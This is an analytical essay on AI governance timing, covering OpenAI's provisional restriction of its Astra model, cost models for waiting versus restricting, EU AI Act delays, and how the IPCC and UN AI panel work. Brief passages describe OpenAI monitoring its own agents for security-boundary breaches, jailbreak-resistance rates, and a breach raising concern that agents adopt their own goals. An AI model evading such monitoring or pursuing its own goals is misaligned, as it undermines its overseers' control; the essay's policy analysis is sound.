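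OpenAI restricted Astra before anyone had settled how capable it was. Its rules require work on safeguards to start when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. In August the company tightened access to the model, monitored what its agents did and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also expand safety testing before any release.

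OpenAI did not announce a complete halt. The 2025 framework requires one at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level, but the example safeguards in that version are for the High level. OpenAI may have specified the stricter ones internally by August, or it may have decided that a "cannot rule out" finding didn't trigger the halt. Its public statements don't settle this. The company chooses the wording of a provisional finding, and that wording can determine whether a halt is required.

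The precautions raised computing costs and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August. Not all of this was due to uncertainty about Astra, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident.

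OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September and reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't hold up a release by refusing to decide, because the framework states that it has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reject their advice, and can act without them. The company's board can reverse the leadership's decision. These rules prevent endless deferral, but they also let the people who want to release a model end the discussion.

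### A rule for choosing between waiting and restricting

Suppose a body has to review a new capability and can either leave the model alone until it finishes or restrict it provisionally. Let p be the probability that the capability is dangerous, L the harm per month if it is dangerous and nobody guards against it, F the monthly cost of a needless restriction, and T the length of the review in months. Then

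expected cost of waiting = p · L · T

expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) · F · T

Waiting is cheaper if pL is less than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p < F / (F + L)

Take p = 0.05, L = 10, F = 1 and T = 12. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 12 = 6 from waiting and 0.95 × 1 × 12 = 11.4 from restricting. The body should wait, because the 5% probability of danger is below the threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. It doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below that threshold. The length of the review doesn't affect the choice, since T multiplies both losses.

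That changes if the harm grows. If it starts at L and doubles every *d* months, the expected cost of waiting becomes

p · L · (d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1)

With a doubling time of 4 months, the loss from waiting is about 20. The loss from restricting is still 11.4, so restricting is now the better choice. Waiting would still be better for a review shorter than about 6.75 months.

The body can do better than either option by waiting at first and restricting the model later. At the start, waiting causes a loss of 0.5 a month and restricting causes a loss of 0.95. The loss from waiting grows, and exceeds the loss from restricting after about 3.7 months. If the body leaves the model alone until then and restricts it for the remaining 8.3 months, the total loss is about 10.5.

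| Assumption, for a 12-month review | Waiting | Restricting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays constant | 6 | 11.4 | Waiting |
| Harm doubles every 4 months | 20.2 | 11.4 | Restricting |
| Harm doubles, and so does the cost of a needless restriction | 20.2 | 38.4 | Waiting |
| Harm doubles, but restriction prevents only half of it | 20.2 | 21.5 | Waiting, just |
| Harm doubles, and a needless restriction stays for 10 extra months | 20.2 | 20.9 | Waiting, just |

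The most doubtful assumption is that harm grows at the same rate as capability. METR's doubling times describe the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage. Harm also depends on how many people misuse the model and how well others defend themselves. It could grow more slowly than task length, or jump when a model can finish an attack that earlier models couldn't.

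More capable models are usually more useful too, so a needless restriction withholds more benefit each month. If the harm and the lost benefits grow at the same rate, rapid progress is not a reason to restrict early. Anyone who argues that it is has to show that the danger is growing faster than the benefits.

A restriction also has to work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a patient attacker can send many requests, so the share of harm prevented may be well below 91.5%. Someone also has to lift the restriction if the review finds no danger. OpenAI can change its settings in a day, while lifting a legal restriction may require another procedure and officials willing to approve it.

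The formulas also leave out the loss from restricting a model that is dangerous. Astra can help defenders find flaws, and restricting it takes away some of that help whatever its risks turn out to be. Counting F in both cases would raise the threshold in the example only from 9% to 10%, but it would matter more for a capability that is both very likely to be dangerous and very useful.

For biological weapons, L may be enormous, because OpenAI's framework concerns harms such as the death or serious injury of thousands of people. If L is a thousand times F, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and treating an uncertain model as High looks sensible even if it is probably harmless. But L is a monthly average, so the damage from a rare catastrophe has to be weighted by the chance that anyone attempts one. A body that counts the full damage of an attack without this weighting will restrict almost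 everything.

### Keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a developer could permanently destroy. If people may later learn that the area is worth more than they thought, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because they can still choose whether to develop it once they know more. Economists call this benefit option value, and it exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

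A developer that publishes a model's parameters makes a similar choice, since it can't recall them from everyone who downloaded them. Suppose publishing has a value of 10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of danger. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than never publishing. But if a review would settle whether the model is safe, and waiting for it would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, the developer could wait and publish only a safe model. That plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, about 4 more than publishing now.

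A developer that offers the model only through its own servers can withdraw it if the review finds a problem. If the harm before withdrawal would be 10 instead of 100, releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, slightly more than waiting. The same uncertainty about a model can therefore justify delaying one kind of release but not another.

A body should postpone steps it can't undo, which is why option value is often an argument for waiting. For the Commission, such a step may be issuing a detailed standard for general-purpose models, because companies would build their procedures around it. When people are already using a model, the harm it does may be harder to undo than a temporary restriction, and in that case option value favours acting early.

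### Waiting to protect a reputation

A regulator may also wait because wrongly approving something would embarrass it more than wrongly delaying it. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled the FDA, the American drug regulator, as an agency that learns about a drug during review and must choose when to stop. Approving a harmful drug damages the agency's reputation, and an approval is hard to undo, so the agency keeps reviewing until the evidence is good enough that learning more isn't worth the wait. Patient groups and journalists put pressure on the agency to decide sooner, and Carpenter found that drugs for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more media coverage tended to win approval faster.

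Under the rule above, concern for its reputation can lower an agency's threshold for restricting a product. Suppose the agency triples the weight it gives to harm from a dangerous product because the public would blame it. In the first example, its threshold falls from 9% to 1/31, or about 3%. At a 5% chance of danger, it would keep the product restricted, although the expected loss to society is almost twice what it would be if the product were left unrestricted.

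A drug stays off the market while the FDA waits. In the EU, a general-purpose model usually stays on the market while a panel waits, so the same concern for reputation could have the opposite effect. The Scientific Panel will be blamed if it sends an alert that proves wrong, but most people will blame the developer if the Panel says nothing and a model causes damage. If the Panel gave a false alarm five times its normal weight, its threshold for restricting the model would rise to 5/15, or about 33%, and it would stay silent at a 30% chance of danger.

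This extends Carpenter's idea, and no public evidence shows that the Panel has behaved this way. Its members could also improve their reputations by being the first to warn. But the extension suggests that people who want earlier warnings should make the Panel's decisions not to warn more visible, for example by asking it to publish which models it considered for an alert and decided against.

### Telling a reasoned deferral from avoidance

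A body with a real reason to defer a decision should be able to say what question it is trying to answer, who will answer it and when, and what rule applies until then. Outsiders can check for these details, even though they can rarely see why the body is waiting.

| Matter | Question | Who answers it | Date | Rule until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for general-purpose models | Not published in detail | The Commission | None | Voluntary code of practice, with no presumption of conformity |
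| Duties for high-risk AI systems | Are standards and national authorities ready? | CEN, CENELEC and the member states | December 2027 and August 2028 | Other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans, apply |
| Acceptable risk to fundamental rights (as of 2024) | How much risk is tolerable for each right and use? | Nobody assigned | None | Companies and inspectors judge case by case |
| GPT-6 Astra | Does it reach the Critical cyber level? | OpenAI's leadership, on its safety group's advice | None announced; answered in 25 days | Stricter controls; work that doesn't meet them pauses |

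OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents meets all four conditions on a much smaller scale. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. This applies whoever is on duty and however much they want the run to continue.

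A body can meet the conditions and still be avoiding a decision. It might postpone the deadline each time it arrives, or choose a question that no available evidence could answer. Conversely, OpenAI gave no date in the Astra case but answered within a month. The interim rule is probably the most useful place to start, because it determines who is harmed if the answer never comes. When the question concerns fundamental rights, that could be a job applicant whom a biased system rejects.

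The Commission could make its deferral much easier to judge, without hurrying the standards, by publishing which parts of the code it is testing, who is collecting the results, and when it will decide whether to request standards.

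## What late and hasty decisions cost, and what fills the gap

When standards are late, somebody is worse off, and lawmakers can partly choose who. Through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, the EU gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems, so the people those systems judge have to wait longer for protection. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards and late national authorities as the reasons for the extension.

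### From a floating date to a fixed one

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
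| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The first proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the duties only once companies had enough help to comply. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the Commission first had to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could be harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications. If it confirmed this on date D, the duties for a hiring system would have started on

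the earlier of (D + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

A decision on 1 February 2027 would have started them on 1 August 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date, because the latest possible date would have come first.

Lawmakers dropped the decision and kept the two latest dates, so companies got the longest postponement the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner. But under the floating date, each month of delay in JTC 21 could have postponed its members' own duties by a month.

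The Commission did not write an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Lawmakers then chose a different option for the dates, which suggests that the Commission had at least one alternative to assess.

### A delay that was visible in advance

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists the vote dates that JTC 21 was forecasting in March 2025. The vote on the quality management draft was forecast for 29 July 2026, four days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, and the vote on the risk management draft for 30 September, almost two months after that start date. The paper also repeats a 2024 expectation that the Official Journal would cite the standards in early 2026, which was already impossible for these two drafts under the forecast dates.

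The Commission's original 23-month deadline was probably too short from the start, since CEN's own median from request to finished standard was 28.5 months.

The Commission proposed the postponement eight months after those forecasts. Lawmakers agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started. Until May, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move but might not. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a competitor that waited.

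### What companies paid

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees, including the French developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their managers' time. A medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology firms expected to pay €200,000–300,000 a year. In a start-up with fewer than 20 employees, one compliance specialist makes up at least 5% of the staff.

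These are forecasts of compliance costs, most of which companies would have to pay even if every standard had arrived on time. Nobody seems to have measured how much the delay added. The interviews suggest that the extra cost arises because, without a standard, a company has to find its own way to show that it meets the law, for example by paying for legal and technical opinions. It also can't be sure which evidence an inspector will accept. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but didn't know which methods of validating the system's performance would count.

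Most of the companies called the August 2026 deadline impractical. They said a single standard typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help, and they expected to have only 6–8 months. But *Making digital regulation work*, a shorter account of the same study, puts the time for one standard at 6–12 months. If the lower figure is right, some companies could have met the old deadline. A few that already followed medical device rules were fairly confident they would.

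The interviewees had an obvious interest in more time. Kilian's interests are mixed, because he sits on the board of the German AI association but also runs CertifAI, an AI testing company that would gain customers from strict duties. Bitkom, another German industry group, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, and lawmakers granted 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products. Companies don't necessarily oppose the law itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study with 15 interviews and a workshop, found broad support for the Act's aims but also concerns about how it would work in practice.

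The new dates may not give companies the time they asked for. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 more than 13 months before December 2027, but companies will have less than a year to implement each of the standards still to come. A standard cited in July 2027 would leave them about five months, less than the period they complained about in 2025.

### What affected people lost

The amendments delay duties under the Act, so someone whom a biased hiring system rejects in early 2027 would not be protected by duties that begin that December. The Commission overlooked this delay when it said in its 2025 proposal that it did not expect the amendments to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they did not alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them.

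The Commission estimated that the whole Omnibus proposal could save €297–433 million, but it gave no comparable figure for the harm to people. As an invented example, suppose a hiring system screens 10,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them for a reason that a proper bias check would have caught. That is 100 people a month, or 1,600 over the 16-month postponement. A real estimate would need the actual rate, which nobody can know without checking the systems, and such checking is part of what the postponed duties require.

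Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply in the meantime. But the high-risk duties include logging and checks on training data, which could give a rejected applicant some of the evidence needed to prove discrimination. Without those records, the applicant can still sue but will find it harder to win.

Many countries had not set up their authorities in time, which weakens the case against postponement. Duties that started in August 2026 would have had little enforcement at first, so people lost less than 16 months of full protection. They still lost some protection, since many companies would probably have complied before enforcement began.

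The more lasting loss is that more products will qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one copy before the duties begin exempts later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the copy of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but systems that only private companies use have no such deadline. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old system as it is, because a major improvement would bring it under the Act.

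Nobody knows how many systems this involves. Kilian and colleagues cite several estimates of the share of AI providers with high-risk systems, from 5–15% in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to 33% in an industry survey of 113 companies.

### What haste can cost

Documented harm from a rushed AI standard is hard to find, partly because few AI standards have any legal effect yet. The Commission's February 2025 review found weaknesses in the draft standards for the AI Act before anyone could rely on the drafts. The argument against haste therefore rests mostly on possible harm.

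A rushed standard could give a poor test legal force. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists immature evaluation practices among the reasons AI is difficult to standardise. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with the faulty tests, was in use for more than a year before OpenAI published its audit. If a harmonised standard had required a minimum score on a test like that, companies could have relied on the score for a presumption of conformity while a committee worked on an amendment.

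Haste can also exclude smaller providers. Few of the providers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were active in standards work, and most small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly". A shorter comment period would hurt them most, because they have nobody whose job is to read drafts. To save time, Kilian and colleagues recommend editing documents only in English, which could make it harder for small firms that work in other languages to take part. They also suggest a free online portal where anyone could read and comment on drafts, which would probably help these firms more than the language rule would hurt them.

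A rushed standard may not save any time, because if the Commission refuses to cite it, companies get no presumption of conformity and the committee has to reopen the text. There is no public sign that this has happened to a finished AI Act standard.

The Omnibus itself is the best-documented example of haste. The Commission proposed it less than nine months before the first deadline and without an impact assessment, and lawmakers had to finish before August. The Omnibus also created more work for the standards bodies, because the Commission must now request further documents, possibly including harmonised standards, that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. These documents are meant to build on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, but only one seems to have been cited so far.

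### The substitutes compared

| Substitute | Speed | Legal force | Openness | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Published 69 days late, but before the duties began | Voluntary; helps signatories show compliance | Free to read; names its chairs | 29 signatories in February 2026 |
| Commission guidelines | Some late, others due in August and September 2027 | Not binding | Free to read | Too incomplete to replace standards |
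| Common specifications | Available only under strict conditions | Presumption of conformity | Published free of charge as EU law | Apparently none for the AI Act |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None | Public text | Too new to judge |
| State laws | New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Binding | Public law | Too new to judge |

The code of practice has worked best so far. It came out on 10 July 2025, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May but 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. The drafters went from the second draft to the final text in less than seven months, while EN 18286 took almost a year just to get from public enquiry to citation.

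The code is also more open about who wrote it. The title page of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names all nine chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, academics, developers, companies that build on the models and civil society groups took part. By contrast, the Commission has no official statistics on who employs the experts who draft JTC 21's standards.

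The code's weakness is its limited legal force. The Commission could originally have approved it through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate, but it can no longer use an implementing act to extend the code to developers that haven't signed.

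### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs the taskforce that helps signatories apply the code. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a compliance newsletter, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories. In March 2026 the taskforce discussed forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. The taskforce could compare what its members do and agree on a forecasting method within a few meetings, whereas a standards committee would need years.

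At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the GPAI Signatory Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern cases where a developer considers going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released one that may be unsafe. No formal standard covers this question, but the AI Office gave guidance quickly. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office said that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

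A taskforce of developers also needs outsiders for this kind of question, because every member could benefit from a generous exception. If they all use one another's releases to justify their own, the exception could become normal practice. A draft standard would at least go through a public enquiry, where others could object.

### Guidelines and common specifications

Guidelines should be the quickest substitute because the Commission can write them without a committee vote, but they have also been late. The AI Act required guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, and the compliance newsletter's headline the next day reported a delay. In November 2025 the Commission listed twelve sets of guidance in preparation. Under the Omnibus, its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply, so a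 company that waits for it will have little time to set up its monitoring.

Common specifications are the only substitute that gives companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt them for reasons that include the standards bodies not delivering in time. Companies that don't follow a common specification have to justify why their own solution is at least as good.

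Kilian and colleagues expected the Commission to extend its deadline to August 2025 and the standards bodies to miss that deadline too, which they did. Yet there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted any common specifications for the AI Act. A second condition may explain this, which is that the Commission can't adopt them if it expects a harmonised standard within about the time it would need to prepare its own text. This avoids duplicate work, but it also means the Commission can't replace a late standard as long as that standard seems nearly finished.

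### The accord and state laws

The gap is different in the United States, where companies have no harmonised standards to wait for. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

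States can pass binding rules. New York's law on frontier AI takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A state law requiring outside audits could force a company to let an auditor in, which the accord can't do.

An auditor needs something to check a company against. Financial auditors use accounting standards, but an AI auditor without an agreed evaluation standard may have to use the company's own safety policy, and a company with a weak policy could then pass easily. Audits therefore make standards more necessary, though a committee could also learn from auditors' reports which methods work.

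### Whether substitutes last, and whether they slow the standards

Only common specifications have a built-in rule for when they end. When the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification.

The code is meant to serve until standards arrive, which the Future of Life Institute expects in August 2027 or later. Since the Commission doesn't seem to have requested standards for general-purpose models yet, 2030 or 2031 is more likely. By then developers will have followed the code for about five years, and the committee writing the standards will probably start from its text. That would be good if the code has worked, but the committee would also inherit whatever the AI Office and the signatories had settled between themselves, including how to treat marginal-risk clauses.

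The code probably also makes the standards less urgent. Developers can already use it to show that they comply, so they have little reason to press the Commission for something stricter. The pressure is greater for high-risk systems, because companies have neither common specifications nor complete guidelines and the duties begin on a fixed date. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but only in the preamble and without a deadline.

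The possibility of common specifications could push JTC 21 to finish its standards if it doesn't want the Commission to write the rules instead. So far, the standards bodies have missed their deadlines without any sign that the Commission would step in. The Commission could make the threat of stepping in more credible by announcing, for each unfinished standard, the date it will start work on its own text.

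## How scientific committees handle comparable questions

Like standards committees, other expert bodies miss deadlines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for 195 governments, has been trying since 2024 to agree on when its next reports should appear. Two younger bodies that assess AI publish much faster, partly because no government has to approve what they write. Other committees judge one case at a time. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees do this for new drugs, and the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) did it in 2011 for two papers on bird flu.

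| Body | Who sets the question | Evidence | How disagreement appears | Who approves the text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, by approving an outline | Literature available by a cut-off date | Graded terms for uncertainty; governments' objections on record | Governments, line by line for the summary | 5–7 years per cycle |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments commission it; the chair and writers choose the content | Existing research, including company reports | Dissenting views in the text | The chair and writers | About a year, with shorter updates |
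| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly sets the mandate; the panel chooses topics | Existing research, including company reports | A general notice that no member endorses every point | Its 40 members | About 4 months for the first report, then yearly |
| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | Trial data and the FDA's own analysis | Votes, with each member's reasons | No joint text; the FDA decides | A day or two, within a review of several months |
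| NSABB (bird flu papers) | The US government | Unpublished manuscripts | Votes | The board agrees its advice; the government decides | Weeks for the first advice, 101 more days to reverse it |

### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own. Governments approve an outline before volunteer authors begin the assessment, so they can shape the result from the start. The book chapter *Governmental approval* describes how some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", although the outline still leaves authors a lot of freedom.

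Drafts go through three reviews: one by experts, one by experts and governments together, and one by governments, who comment on the summary. An older version of the rules, in the National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, normally allows eight weeks for the expert review and never less than six.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. They only "accept" the longer chapters, which according to IPCC (2018) means that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not been negotiated line by line. Apart from minor editing, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and the IPCC must identify those changes in writing (IPCC (2024)). Negotiations over the summary can therefore lead to changes in the scientific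 text behind it.

Approval also favours large delegations. Governments often receive the final draft of the summary a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*, another book chapter. A country with two delegates can't check much of it in that time.

The IPCC expresses uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A government that still objects to part of a text can ask for its view to be recorded.

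Each IPCC report has a cut-off date for literature. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told the Hindustan Times that later assessments can consider research that misses the date (*IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*). A paper published a month late may have to wait more than five years to be considered, but most of what the IPCC reports about the atmosphere will still be true by then.

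### Six failures to agree on a timetable

In January 2024, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change met in Istanbul and decided that its seventh assessment would end with an overall report in late 2029. They did not set dates for the three main reports, on climate science, impacts and mitigation. European countries, small island states and many others want all three published before November 2028, when governments will assess progress towards the Paris Agreement's goals.

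At the October 2025 session in Lima, the IPCC proposed approving the reports in May, June and July 2028 (Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*). Governments rejected both this proposal and a compromise that allowed more time for the work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)*. They failed again to agree in Bangkok in March 2026. At the sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October, Skea suspended the session with the dates and the budget still unsettled. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as supporting 2029 for the reports on impacts and mitigation.

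Those who want more time for the IPCC's report have a serious argument. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, said a very fast process wouldn't be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries do the work unpaid, and some struggle to publish their research in time for the IPCC to use it. But a late report would also suit an oil-selling government that doesn't want new evidence available in 2028. More than 30 countries hinted at this motive in a joint statement about "entrenched interests". Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a government has, because both lead to the same vote.

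Zambia said the reports could be ready in time if the IPCC avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. Governments that only wanted a fairer process should find this offer attractive, so their response could show whether that is all they want. However, paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*.

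The number of members makes agreement harder. If each of *n* members independently has a probability *q* of refusing a proposal, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − q)^n

If every member must accept a proposal and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, a body of 40 has a 67% chance of agreeing, and a body of 195 has a 14% chance. Governments bargain and form groups, so they don't refuse independently. The calculation still shows why a body of 195 can fail to agree even when nearly every member would accept a proposal.

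So far, the dispute has delayed the decision about dates more than it has delayed the science. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter promising to keep working promptly, and two of the three groups are preparing their first drafts for review.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain agreed to an international report on the science of AI safety. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

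The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes how its writers work with an advisory panel of nominees from thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees comment on drafts and advise the chair, but the writers have the final say over the content. The report is supposed to explain where experts disagree and why. The writers should seek consensus, but if they can't agree, they can include the dissenting view.

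Even this faster process fell behind. Writing on the first report ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on several hard benchmarks. Bengio added a chair's note about the results before publication, which he could hardly have done over the new year if 30 governments had needed to approve it. The team also published shorter updates in October and November 2025 so that readers didn't have to wait for the second full report.

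### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger political mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and can add briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot address military uses of AI.

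The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the text. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The deadline was fixed because the report was meant for a conference of governments in Geneva the following week.

Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" that doesn't commit any member to every point. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said it had been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). Not committing members to every point lets 40 people finish a text quickly, but readers can't tell which findings some members doubted. It would be useful to know, for example, whether 39 members or 25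 supported a finding about the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. The report does list subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including how large that risk is and whether existing rules for AI work.

The panel was more explicit in its September brief on the Hugging Face breach. It treated careless cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the possibility that training leads agents to adopt their own goals as the graver concern. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't find the uncertainty reassuring either (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). Bengio said at the time that experts still disagree about what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026).

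Both AI reports use evidence that the IPCC would probably treat with more caution. The UN panel cites preprints, METR's website and Anthropic's own account of Mythos, which makes its evidence recent. The table compares the lag between evidence and publication in three reports. The last column shows how much a model's time horizon would grow during that lag if it doubled every four months.

| Report | Latest evidence | Published | Gap | Growth in time horizon |
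|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical science, sixth assessment | 31 January 2021 | 9 August 2021 | 190 days | 2.9 times |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024, apart from the chair's note | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | 1.4 times |
| UN panel, preliminary report | 28 May 2026 or later | 1 July 2026 | 34 days at most | 1.2 times |

The two AI reports don't provide fully independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report.

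### What government approval adds

An IPCC summary is influential because every member government has approved it, which makes it awkward for any of them to dismiss its findings as bad science later. According to *Inside the deadlock*, IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and international courts have cited IPCC reports.

Governments have made no such commitment to the AI reports. When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members in February 2026, an American representative said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates (Inquirer). The panel can publish its findings without American approval, but it may struggle to get the United States to respond to them, even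 though they matter most for American companies.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, describes how this design came about in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in choosing experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resulting resolution did not define the panel's rules of procedure, while the IPCC's rules come from a plenary of all its members.

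Keeping governments out doesn't make a panel independent of companies. Oweke counts four UN panel members who work mainly for large American technology firms. One is Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, who said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The EU's Scientific Panel would have to exclude her under its rule on AI providers, though her view may be sound and few people know frontier models better. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel's report leaves unresolved how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel could partly answer this criticism by publishing its members' declarations and any decisions about who stepped aside from the brief on OpenAI.

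### Votes that don't bind the FDA

The FDA decides when to consult an advisory committee and writes the questions. Committee members read the company's trial results and the agency's analysis of them, and listen to patients and other members of the public. They don't have to agree on a text. They all vote at the same moment, so that nobody can follow the others, and then explain their votes aloud. The vote is only advice to the FDA. Carpenter modelled the agency's concern about its own reputation.

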